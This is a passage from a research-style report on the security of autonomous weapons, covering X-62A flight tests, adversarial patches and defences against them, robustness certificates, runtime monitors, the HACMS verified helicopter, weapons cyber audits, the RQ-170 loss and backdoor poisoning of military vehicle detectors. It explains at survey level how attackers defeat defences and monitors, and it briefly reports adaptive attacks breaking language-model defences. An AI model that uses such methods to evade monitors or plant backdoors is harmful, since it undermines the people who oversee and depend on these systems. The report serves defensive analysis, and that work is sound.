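Finally, engineers can put conventional safeguards around the learned part. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), for example, studies a learned autopilot for formation flying, paired with a separate system that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. Such limits can block whole classes of bad outcomes, whatever causes them, but only outcomes that someone has written down as a rule. KataGo's rule against ending the game early worked perfectly, but KataGo then lost in another way. A rule can much more easily keep a weapon out of a forbidden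 area than stop an opponent from luring it into a poor decision elsewhere.

### The X-62A flight tests

The best-documented military tests of learned control used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California. Learned software first flew the aircraft in late 2022 under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, and fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023.

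The Air Current describes a safety system, originally proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said they left this system unchanged because they were handing the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". According to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots could also disengage the software themselves but never had to during the dogfights.

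The programme introduced the software gradually. In the first flights, it faced simulated adversaries with simulated weapons and behaved somewhat differently than in simulation (DARPA, 2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 flights before the dogfights began, which then progressed from defensive to offensive flying. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

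Shield AI, one of the companies that wrote the software, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that the rules required the aircraft to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The company expected its software to win more than 90 percent of the engagements it began on the offensive and to lose fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. It trained the software in simulation against a "league" of increasingly capable opponents, and test pilots' comments led to changes between flights.

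League training is more demanding than practice against a single opponent, but it resembles the population methods that still lost to a dedicated attacker in Street Fighter. Meeting the win-rate targets wouldn't rule out this weakness either. KataGo would have met almost any such target against ordinary opponents in the same month it lost 97 percent of its games against a dedicated attacker.

There appears to be no public report of a test in which someone studied the frozen software and trained an opponent specifically to make it fail. Neither Shield AI's account nor the magazine's report of the official briefing mentions one. The human pilots provided real opposition, but DARPA has classified the dogfight results, and it may have classified other tests too. The published safety record doesn't show whether an opponent could exploit the software, because the same tactic could defeat it in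 every fight without bringing it near any of the 200 limits.

Testing has since expanded. Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A, and The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the company's claim that people can monitor and control such software in real time. In April 2026 the school tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to Tinker Air Force Base (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 interceptions of a live target in eight flights, with targeting information from an operational sensor. Using such a sensor brings the software closer to real use, but also means that deceiving the sensor could mislead the policy. In July, DARPA (2026) announced AI-controlled flights of another F-16, a converted standard fighter,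 with a human supervising.

An expendable weapon would not have the safety pilot who helps protect the X-62A. However, the developers already have the exact software, a good simulator and, according to Shield AI, the capacity to run millions of simulated dogfights a day, all of which an enemy would struggle to get. They could train dedicated attackers far more easily than an enemy could, and have pilots check in the air whether any weakness found was real.

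## Do defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

Few defences hold against an attacker who adapts. Some make attacks weaker or harder to carry out even when the attacker knows about them, and a few are mathematically proven to work, though only against faint changes to the input or a small patch. Many others looked strong until someone designed an attack against them. An army has to expect its opponents to design such attacks, because a weapon may stay in service for years and opponents will recover some of the copies that crash.

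### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training has held up longest. Engineers attack the model while they are training it, and teach it the correct answers for the attacked pictures. They are trying to solve this problem:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* its correct label and *θ* the settings of the model *f*. The attacker adds a change *δ* from the set Δ of allowed changes, *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over the training pictures. The defender chooses the settings that minimise the average error when an attacker who knows those settings makes the worst allowed change to every picture.

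Searching for the worst change takes a lot of computing, and a search that uses less can fail without any obvious sign. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), models trained with a basic one-step search labelled 85 percent of ordinary small pictures correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard test that combines several attacks, they got none right. The best method in that comparison scored 42 percent under AutoAttack but 51 percent under a weaker attack, so a robustness score also depends on the strength of the attack used in the test.

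More thorough training makes models more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published models on the same set of small pictures, with attacks limited to changes of at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robust models labelled 27 to 64 percent of attacked pictures correctly, and 82 to 94 percent of ordinary ones. An undefended reference model labelled more than 99 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. A weapon with such a defence would therefore make more mistakes than an undefended one when neither is under attack.

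The protection also depends on which changes the model was trained against. A model trained against faint changes to the whole picture may still fail when someone adds a bold sticker. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for research proposals, identified this as the main weakness of adversarial training.

### Filtering suspicious inputs

Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it that looks for patches and blanks them out. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine such filters on pictures of pedestrians, using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. Without a filter, the detectors scored an average of 31 out of 100 on patched pictures. The three best filters raised this to about 76. Of these three, PAD took around 30 seconds per picture, which is far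 too slow for a weapon in flight, while NutNet took about 0.07 seconds.

Those patches were designed without accounting for the filters. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks with full knowledge of each filter, the attacks got past several. PAD held up best, which they attribute to its complexity, since it relies on a large additional model that makes the attack hard to compute. They give a similar reason for the resistance of a filter that uses randomness. Neither reason is very reassuring, because a better attacker may find another way to do the computation.

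Two other filters have a sounder basis because they look for properties that a patch needs to work, such as causing an unusually strong response inside the model. An attacker who removes such a property also weakens the patch. However, both filters were among the weakest against ordinary patches, with averages of 57 and 59.

Patches that look like natural pictures also got past most filters, but they did much less damage: undefended detectors still scored above 70. In a test with printed patches photographed by phone from up to 9 metres away, PAD did worse than many of its rivals because it mistook people for patches and blanked them out. In a weapon, that mistake would hide a real object even without an attack.

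### Why defences that looked strong failed

In many attacks, the attacker repeatedly calculates which small change to the input would lower the model's confidence most, and makes that change. The calculation uses the model's gradient, which measures how its output responds to small changes in the input. A defence can disrupt this calculation without removing the weakness, for example by adding a processing step that leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. The attack then stalls, and the defence appears to work in testing. Researchers call this effect obfuscated gradients. An attacker who notices it can estimate the gradient another way.

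*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how often researchers have broken published defences. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images. A later team examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and got past all seven that relied on obfuscated gradients. Another team defeated all thirteen defences it chose from work published between 2018 and 2020.

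Some recent defences still fail against attackers who adapt. One type adds "dummy" labels, which the system converts back into the correct label. A standard attack pushes the picture towards a dummy label, the easiest one to reach, and stops there, so the system still gives the correct label. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that common tests therefore severely overestimate these defences. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers can also bypass leading defences that alter the scores a model returns to stop attacks that rely on repeated queries. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models.

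There is some evidence that defences can hold against an attacker who adapts. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) kept its performance against two adaptive attacks and did better than two earlier defences. But two attacks are a small sample, and the defence targets attacks that need repeated queries, which matter less for weapons than for online services.

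Adapting an attack used to take expertise that few people had. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether AI agents can break published defences by themselves. Its designers considered this hard but possible for the models of early 2025. If agents become good at it, more opponents will be able to adapt their attacks, and sooner. Developers could use the same agents to test a weapon's defences before fielding it.

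*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work with large models. This conclusion is about commercial systems that process both images and text. A weapon that only has to recognise a few kinds of vehicle is easier to defend in some respects, but its opponents have more reason to attack it.

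### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA launched GARD in 2019 because new attacks kept defeating new defences. It sought a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against whole classes of attack, and a shared way of testing those defences. The call for proposals covered pictures, video and sound, and included poisoned training data. It excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military data, and limited researchers to published attacks, so GARD could advance the science of defence but did not test weapons.

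DARPA planned to measure the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovered:

recovered share = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

*N* is the accuracy without an attack, *P* the accuracy of an undefended system under attack, and *M* the accuracy of the defended system under attack. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 percent and a defence raises it to 50 percent, the defence recovers 40 of the 80 points lost, a share of 0.5. The target share for images was 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

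DARPA does not appear to have published final scores against these targets. The best score in *VanillaBench*, 64 percent, gives a rough idea of how ambitious they were. If the attack reduces an undefended model from 99 percent to zero, the recovered share is about 0.65, below the second target. GARD used different tests, so its results may have been better or worse.

The clearest public finding concerns testing. According to DARPA (2021), researchers often believed that a defence would work against many attacks, then discovered that minor variations defeated it. GARD's teams responded by releasing shared tools:

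- Armory, a virtual testbed in which researchers can run defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that existed before GARD and that the programme expanded.
- APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes.
- A set of deliberately flawed defences from Google Research, on which people can practise finding the faults.

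The practice set is a sensible idea, since inventors have so often missed weaknesses in their own defences that other researchers then found.

The programme's tests were not always very realistic. GARD's seventh evaluation, as described in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), used scenes from a driving simulator and added the patches digitally afterwards. This setup left out many of the conditions that made printed patches fail in the desert. Other evaluations may have covered them, since under the original call each phase was to include at least one physical test.

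In March 2024, Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use. According to CSIS's transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), he also said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but he did not name a weapon that uses them. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

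A year after the transfer, DARPA (2025) told prospective SABER contractors in a slide that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". The Pentagon had tools for testing models but still had no established way of attacking complete systems in realistic conditions.

### ARMOR, a defence for cameras that look down on cars

Armies have few good pictures of the right objects from the right angle, and ARMOR, which Wang and colleagues presented in August 2026, addresses this shortage. The researchers used 843 pictures from a fixed camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. They first trained a detector in the ordinary way. Then they blacked out everything except the cars and put random patterns on the cars' roofs, so that the detector would learn to recognise a car without relying on its background or an unobstructed roof. Finally, they mixed the original pictures back in,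 because otherwise the detector reported cars that were not there.

The researchers compared ARMOR with an undefended detector, ordinary extra training, PAD, image compression and randomised smoothing, which adds noise. They also tried adversarial training but left it out of the comparison because it was unstable and gave poor results with so few pictures. The table gives the average confidence that a car is present; detectors usually ignore anything below 0.50.

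| Detector | No patch | Patch made for the undefended detector | Patch made with knowledge of the trained detector | Printed patch on a real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary extra training | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The researchers tested ARMOR against attacks designed to defeat it. None of the other defences scored above 0.30 in that test, even though PAD, compression and smoothing faced an easier version, in which the researchers reused the patch made for the underlying detector instead of designing one against the defence.

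ARMOR's inventors tried five variations on their attack, and the most effective one lowered ARMOR's average confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just under the usual threshold of 0.50. ARMOR also failed on some cars when the average was 0.62. Confidence varied between cars with a standard deviation of 0.20, so if it followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the cars would fall below the threshold. The inventors' changes to the attack were fairly simple, and a separate team with more time might lower confidence further.

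The printed patches were an easier test because the researchers had made them for the undefended detector. Results from a drone above a car park were encouraging, averaging 0.71 against a patch designed for ARMOR. ARMOR did worse on moving cars, and a weapon that targets moving vehicles would need better results. In a test with three palm-sized toy cars and motion blur, ARMOR's confidence without any patch was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a detector given ordinary extra training.

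ARMOR is good evidence that a defence can keep much of its value after the attacker learns about it. It is much weaker evidence about weapons, since all the targets were cars and the main test set had only 63 pictures from one street.

### What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's output cannot change under any alteration to its input within a stated limit. The proof therefore covers even attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. If the limit included everything an opponent could do, attackers could no longer succeed by adapting.

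The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a proof in 2019. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. A small deliberate change has little effect on the vote because the noise is much larger. The label is certain to stay the same if the change is shorter than this radius:

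radius = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here *σ* is the noise level, *p*₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *p*₂ is the probability for the runner-up. The normal quantile Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *p* of the values lies. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28:

radius = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

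The formula works because a change of length *d* can lower the winner's quantile by at most *d*/*σ* and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. A change of 0.64 can move each by up to 1.28, which in the worst case brings both probabilities to 0.5 and ties the vote. Any shorter change leaves the winner ahead. In practice, the software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

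The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture. If the attacker changes all of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by the same amount, a length of 0.64 allows each number to change by only about 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Changing every number by 0.03, as in the faint changes discussed above, would give a length of about 11.6, or 18 times the radius.

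A visible pattern is even further outside the limit. Changing a single pixel by 0.5 in all three colours gives a length of 0.87. A patch that covers 1 percent of the picture and changes every number in it by 0.5 has a length of about 19, some 30 times the radius. The certificate gives no guarantee against such a patch, although the patch may still fail. In the ARMOR tests, randomised smoothing performed poorly even against random patterns on the roofs, with an average confidence of 0.46. Wang and colleagues also consider it impractical for detectors because it can require thousands of model runs per picture.

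### Certificates for patches

Other certificates assume a patch of a given size and allow the attacker to print anything inside it. The software covers one part of the picture at a time with a blank square, choosing positions so that at least one square hides the whole patch, wherever it is. PatchCleanser, a widely used method, then adds a second square to each view. If the first square has hidden the patch, a second should not change the label, so the software can identify the clean view and accept its label. The proof holds for a picture if the model labels it correctly under every pair of these squares.

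The table shows results for ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, with a patch that covers 2 percent of each picture. The first three rows come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and the last two from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Ordinary pictures labelled correctly | Pictures labelled correctly with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing (2020) | 44% | 14% |
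| PatchCleanser | 84% | 62% |
| CertMask | 85% | 76% |
| MRCert, certificate for the clean picture | 81% | 40% |
| MRCert, certificate that survives an attack | 81% | 16% |

Progress since 2020 has been quick, but CertMask's figure deserves some caution. CertMask saves time by leaving out the second round of squares. Its four theorems show that enough squares will cover the patch, but they don't show that the final vote must then produce the correct label.

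MRCert's lower figures reflect a harder task. Most earlier methods based on blank squares certify clean pictures, which are available in testing but not reliably in use, because a weapon's camera may already be looking at a patch. MRCert can certify the picture it receives, even if that picture contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 pictures with a patch covering about 0.5 percent of each. MRCert gave a correct, certified label to 35 percent of the pictures that the undefended model then got wrong, while an earlier method did so for none. With a patch covering 2 percent, MRCert's share was 25 percent. Processing 50,000 pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

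These certificates usually assume one patch of a known maximum size, but an opponent need not respect those limits. Zhou and colleagues tested two earlier methods, and neither could certify any picture against two patches of about 5 percent each. A certificate also proves only that the label will stay the same, so if the model mislabels the clean picture, the software can certify the wrong answer.

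Most of the figures are for models that assign one label to a whole image, which is easier than finding several vehicles in a landscape. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for detectors. Against a single patch of a standard type, these scored about 70 out of 100, while the three best uncertified filters scored 85 to 87. However, the attacker in that test did not adapt to the filters, and the certified defences keep their guarantee even against an attacker who adapts.

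For weapons, the most serious difficulty is that the blank square has to hide the patch without hiding the object. This is possible with a small sticker on a tank, but not with a pattern painted over the whole tank, because any square that covers the pattern also covers the tank. A patch also fills more of the picture as the weapon approaches, so a certificate that holds at long range may no longer apply during the final seconds.

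### Monitors and a safe fallback

A weapon may not need to be right every time if it can detect when its output is unreliable. A runtime monitor is separate software that checks the system during use and switches to a simpler, safer behaviour when it detects a problem. The safety system on the X-62A works this way. A weapon without a safety pilot could break off the attack, keep searching without permission to fire, or refer the decision to its operator.

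Some monitors also come with a proof. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that guarantees a warning whenever a patch of limited size makes the model mislabel a certified picture. Giving a warning is easier than recovering the correct label, and it may be enough for a weapon that is about to fire. Here too, the guarantee does not cover larger patches, nor does it cover pictures that the method cannot certify.

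An attacker can study an ordinary monitor like any other defence, as the ten defeated detection methods show. A monitor is harder to defeat if it checks something the attack does not control. A patch may change how the system labels a vehicle, but it cannot easily change the speed that radar measures or move the weapon into its permitted area.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it wrongly flags one picture in 1,000, and the weapon processes 30 pictures a second, it will raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Engineers can require the alarm to persist over several pictures, but this makes a brief attack more likely to go unnoticed. An opponent can also set off the alarm on purpose to make the weapon break off its attack.

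A weapon's fallback behaviour needs to be designed as carefully as the alarm that triggers it. A weapon that flies home when satellite signals look suspicious needs another way to navigate, and one that hands the decision to its operator needs a working radio link. The weapon also should not treat an alarm as proof that it has found a hidden target, because anyone can print an adversarial patch, and a civilian may be driving the vehicle that carries it.

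## Can takeover through software, data or communications be ruled out?

Takeover through software, data or communications cannot be ruled out for a whole weapon. Engineers can prove that an intruder in one part of a weapon's software cannot reach another part, and an American helicopter with such software withstood attackers who already controlled one of its programs. But these proofs do not protect against stolen credentials, or against a recognition model that someone corrupted before delivery. They are also far from normal practice. When testers attacked American weapons between 2012 and 2017, they found serious weaknesses in nearly all of them.

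An opponent has three broad routes to control:

- **Software:** breaking into the weapon's computers, much as a criminal breaks into an office network.
- **Communications:** capturing the command link, by forging orders or by stealing the identity of someone entitled to give them.
- **Data:** corrupting the training data or the model before the weapon reaches its user.

Poisoning can plant a backdoor that gives an opponent control over the weapon similar to that of a takeover, though it is not takeover in the strict sense because nobody sends the weapon orders. Jamming a command link is not takeover either, because it cuts off the operator's control without giving control to the opponent.

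An intruder with enough control of a weapon can also disable its defences against deception. The monitor that makes the weapon break off its attack, for example, is a program that the intruder can switch off.

### A helicopter that contained its intruders

The best argument that takeover can be ruled out comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran tests on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Boeing's engineers believed that the original helicopter was immune to cyber attack, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that a red team of professional testers broke into it within an hour. The testers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere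 they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the researchers who supplied the helicopter's new operating system.

The helicopter's mission computer, which handled the radio and the camera, ran one large program on ordinary Linux. An attacker who broke into any part of it could reach the rest, and from there the computer that flew the aircraft. The HACMS team divided the program into compartments and ran them on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls what each compartment may read, change and send. They rewrote critical communication and control code in a language that prevents many common programming errors. They left the camera software on Linux in its own compartment and expected it to have flaws.

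The red team then had six weeks and access to the designs and source code, but failed to break in. Next, the researchers gave it full control of the camera compartment, to imitate a successful attack on old software, but it could not break out of the compartment. The team repeated the test in flight in 2017, with people on board. One attack used rogue camera software to try to change the helicopter's route, and another used an infected USB device to try to spread a virus from the data-logging software. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

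This is unusually good evidence because the attackers knew the design, had weeks to work and started from inside. Most defences against adversarial patches have faced easier tests. In its final report, the red team judged that the vehicles could withstand most kinds of attack, and that even hardened systems already in service seldom did so well. Some kinds of attack might still succeed, however, and an enemy might have years to work instead of six weeks.

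DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system since, including at a public hacking event, and that it has applied the same tools to satellites and self-driving trucks. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* reports that a red team inside the system of an off-road vehicle, the MRZR, could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved.

### What the researchers proved, and what they assumed

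Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification states, with a computer checking every step. Ordinary testing can only try some of a program's possible behaviours, but a proof covers all of them. The central argument about seL4 is a chain:

machine code ⊆ source code ⊆ specification ⊆ isolation

Each name stands for a set of possible behaviours, and ⊆ means that the set on its right contains the set on its left. So if every behaviour the specification allows keeps the compartments apart, every behaviour of the machine code does too. Under a suitable access policy, a compartment cannot gain more authority than the policy gives it or change data without permission. With a stricter configuration, it also cannot obtain information about another compartment without permission.

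These guarantees greatly reduce the amount of software that engineers have to trust. The original mission computer ran 87,000 lines of code, and a mistake in any of them might have let an attacker through. In the new design, orders from outside reach the flight computer only through a component that checks that the sender is authorised. If the kernel, which has only about 10,000 lines, blocks every other path, a flaw in the camera software cannot produce a false order.

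DARPA claims more than this, writing that such a proof "implies someone cannot hack it". The researchers' own account is more careful. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of system security, and that the step from the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. It and related accounts describe several other gaps:

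- The proof that the compartments start up correctly covered a detailed model of the start-up program, not its actual code.
- It did not rule out timing channels, through which an intruder learns secrets by measuring how long operations take.
- The complete chain of proofs applied to one family of processors, ARMv7. The helicopter's original mission computer used a different family, so the complete proof would have covered it only after a change of hardware.
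- The flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system. The team accepted this because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world.
- The proof simplified how the processor's memory hardware works, according to *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), and Heiser (2020) lists the correctness of the proof-checking program among its assumptions.

The red team did not get in through any of these gaps, but an attack through any of them could succeed without contradicting the proof. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, claims only that systems built this way could be "significantly more secure than current norms". Her description fits the evidence better than DARPA's.

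Cofer and colleagues did not count an authorised user's orders as attacks, even an order that destroys the aircraft, because a designer should not limit in advance what a legitimate commander may do. They concede that if an attacker takes over that user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". They also assumed that an opponent could always jam the radio. The proof therefore covers who can give orders through the software, but does not guarantee that orders arrive or that the person giving them is loyal.

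Cost limits how widely armies can use the method. DARPA says the tools require expertise that few programmers have and more upfront investment than ordinary development, though it expects savings later. The Little Bird result is encouraging on this point because Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the rebuilding.

### Why the proof does not extend to perception

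*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that an intruder in the helicopter's camera compartment could do no worse than send incorrect data to the program that managed the mission. That was tolerable on a test helicopter, but on an autonomous weapon the data from that compartment could be the list of targets. An intruder could add, remove or relabel objects on the list without leaving the compartment, so the weapon could attack the wrong thing even if the isolation worked perfectly.

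The mission program on the helicopter checked what the camera software sent. Such a check can reject a garbled message or a report of a vehicle moving impossibly fast, but it cannot detect that a bus has been labelled a tank unless another sensor contradicts the label. Designers can still limit the damage by putting the permitted area, the time limit and the operator's order to stop in a separate, verified compartment. An intruder in the camera software could then misdirect the weapon only within those limits.

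A deeper difficulty is that nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, exactly which pictures show a tank, which is why engineers train models on examples. The researchers did have an exact specification for what a kernel should do when one program tries to read another's memory. Robustness certificates for image models avoid the problem because they do not require the label to be right. Verified software would run a badly trained model correctly, and an adversarial patch would still fool that model as it would on any other computer.

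### What auditors found in ordinary weapons programmes

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that nearly all major Pentagon weapons programmes that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had cybersecurity weaknesses that could endanger their missions. Testers took partial or full control of systems with fairly simple tools. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same ones again.

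The weapons' operators often did not notice the testers' attacks. When testers imitated an attack by restarting one system, its operators were not suspicious because unexplained crashes were normal for it. Another system had the false-alarm problem of runtime monitors. Its intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but users had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

The audit could make the situation look worse than it was. The weapons were still in development, so their builders could fix them before anyone used them in combat. Some were more secure than others, and one kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access. GAO withheld the weapons' names, and its review covered major programmes, including ships and aircraft, rather than autonomous weapons specifically. A small munition with few connections may offer an attacker fewer ways in than a ship or aircraft.

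Other features of the tests probably made the systems look more secure than they were. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers mostly imitated attackers of low or moderate skill, and the tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. Some programme officials complained that testers had received more information than a real enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, dismissed the complaint because an enemy does not share the testers' limits on time and money. Their argument is stronger, especially for expendable weapons, since an enemy can recover and study the ones that crash.

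The audit is compatible with the HACMS tests because it examined what programmes had usually achieved, while the tests showed what a well-funded team could achieve on two aircraft. Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, but some had no test results and cited the security controls they had installed. Testers routinely defeated such controls when programmes had set them up badly.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reported that the Pentagon had since increased its cyber testing, and officials told GAO that they had better access to expertise. But some contracts in that review had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and a contractor has to meet only the terms in the contract. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines plans two important cyber tests after production starts,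 although Pentagon guidance recommended doing them during development, when faults are easier to fix. The programme's officials say that their schedule balances risk against urgency.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) also wants programmes to find cyber vulnerabilities earlier, while repairs are cheaper, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It warns that gaps in testing capability prevent the Pentagon from confirming that weapons can withstand emerging threats, and it asks for sustained investment in equipment that can imitate those threats, including ones that use AI. It made this request while facing a large proposed budget cut.

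Neither the contract review nor one bomber's schedule measures how often testers still break in. The finding for 2012 to 2017 may therefore be out of date, but showing that American weapons are now secure would require the same kind of test results.

### The command link and the captured RQ-170

An opponent may find it easier to imitate the operator than to break into the weapon. The original HACMS quadcopter accepted unencrypted messages, and the red team easily hijacked them. The rebuilt version checked that each order came from an authorised sender. In a flight test reported by Cofer and colleagues, it completed its mission while attackers tried to take it over by radio.

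Strong cryptographic checks make forged orders a manageable problem, provided the keys stay secret. If the communications link fails, the aircraft follows instructions its designers chose in advance, such as flying home. An autonomous weapon can also operate with no link at all, which rules out takeover through forged orders but also means that nobody can call the weapon off.

The most famous supposed takeover is Iran's capture of an American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth reconnaissance drone, in December 2011. Iranian media first reported that the armed forces had shot it down. Iran then showed a largely intact aircraft on television and said its electronic warfare specialists had brought it down. Later that month, the *Christian Science Monitor* published an interview with an unnamed Iranian engineer, who said Iran had fed the drone a false position so that it landed in Iran as if at its own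 base.

The United States acknowledged losing a drone, and President Obama said it had asked for the aircraft back. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan had said that the operators of a missing drone lost control of it, and American officials attributed the loss to a malfunction. The public evidence therefore shows that Iran obtained an RQ-170 in fairly good condition, but not how it did so.

The intact airframe does not prove a takeover, because a drone that loses its link or engine power may come down without breaking up. Iran's display also hid the underside, so viewers could not judge how hard the aircraft had landed. The engineer's account is possible in principle. In 2012 a University of Texas team misled a small civilian helicopter drone with false GPS signals in an authorised test. But that drone relied on open civilian signals, whereas American military receivers can use encrypted ones,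 and nobody has published the RQ-170's navigation records. Both governments also had reasons to prefer their own version, since Iran's made its engineers look skilful and the American one let Washington avoid admitting a weakness.

If the engineer was right, the aircraft was captured by spoofing rather than takeover, and the HACMS proof would not have prevented it. A verified aircraft would have rejected a forged order to land in Iran, but the proof does not show that the position from its satellite receiver is correct.

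Whatever caused the loss, it may have helped Iran copy the aircraft. Iran later displayed what it called copies, and in 2018 Israeli officials said that an Iranian drone Israel had shot down was modelled on the RQ-170. An opponent who recovers an autonomous weapon in similar condition may also get a copy of its recognition model.

### Poisoned training data and borrowed models

Military developers often start from public data sets and models that others have trained. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes building military recognition systems without these as extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. Anyone who can tamper with a popular public data set might therefore influence a weapon without any contact with the army that uses it.

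Researchers at TNO tested this on 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a visible pattern to some of the training pictures and changed their labels to "military truck", so that a detector would learn to connect the pattern with trucks. Then they trained two detectors on the altered data and measured how often the pattern caused the intended mistake. The attacker in this experiment could change both the pictures and the labels, but did not need access to the finished detector.

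| Share of training pictures altered | Intended mistakes when the pattern was present | Score on ordinary pictures (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 94–95 |
| 20% (one detector only) | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| 30% | 17–39% | 77–86 |
| 40% | 35–52% | 62–77 |

The attacker had to corrupt 40 percent of the pictures to succeed about half the time, and by then the detector performed so badly on ordinary pictures that its developers would probably have noticed. The detectors also classified many vehicles as trucks when the pattern was absent, often about as frequently as when it was present. They may have learned from the wrong labels regardless of the pattern, in which case the experiment produced a bad detector rather than a backdoor. Training another detector on the same wrong labels without the pattern would help show which explanation is right.

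Liezenga and colleagues also built AutoDetect, a program that looks for such patterns in training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Because the network was trained on ordinary photographs, it rebuilds unusual patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the error in each small region of a picture and flags the picture if the largest error is far outside the normal range.

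On the military pictures, AutoDetect scored 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 94 percent of the time. PAD, the patch filter that did well in tests on pedestrians, scored 0.902 on the same pictures and needed far more computation. On two larger public data sets, AutoDetect scored 0.965 and 0.970.

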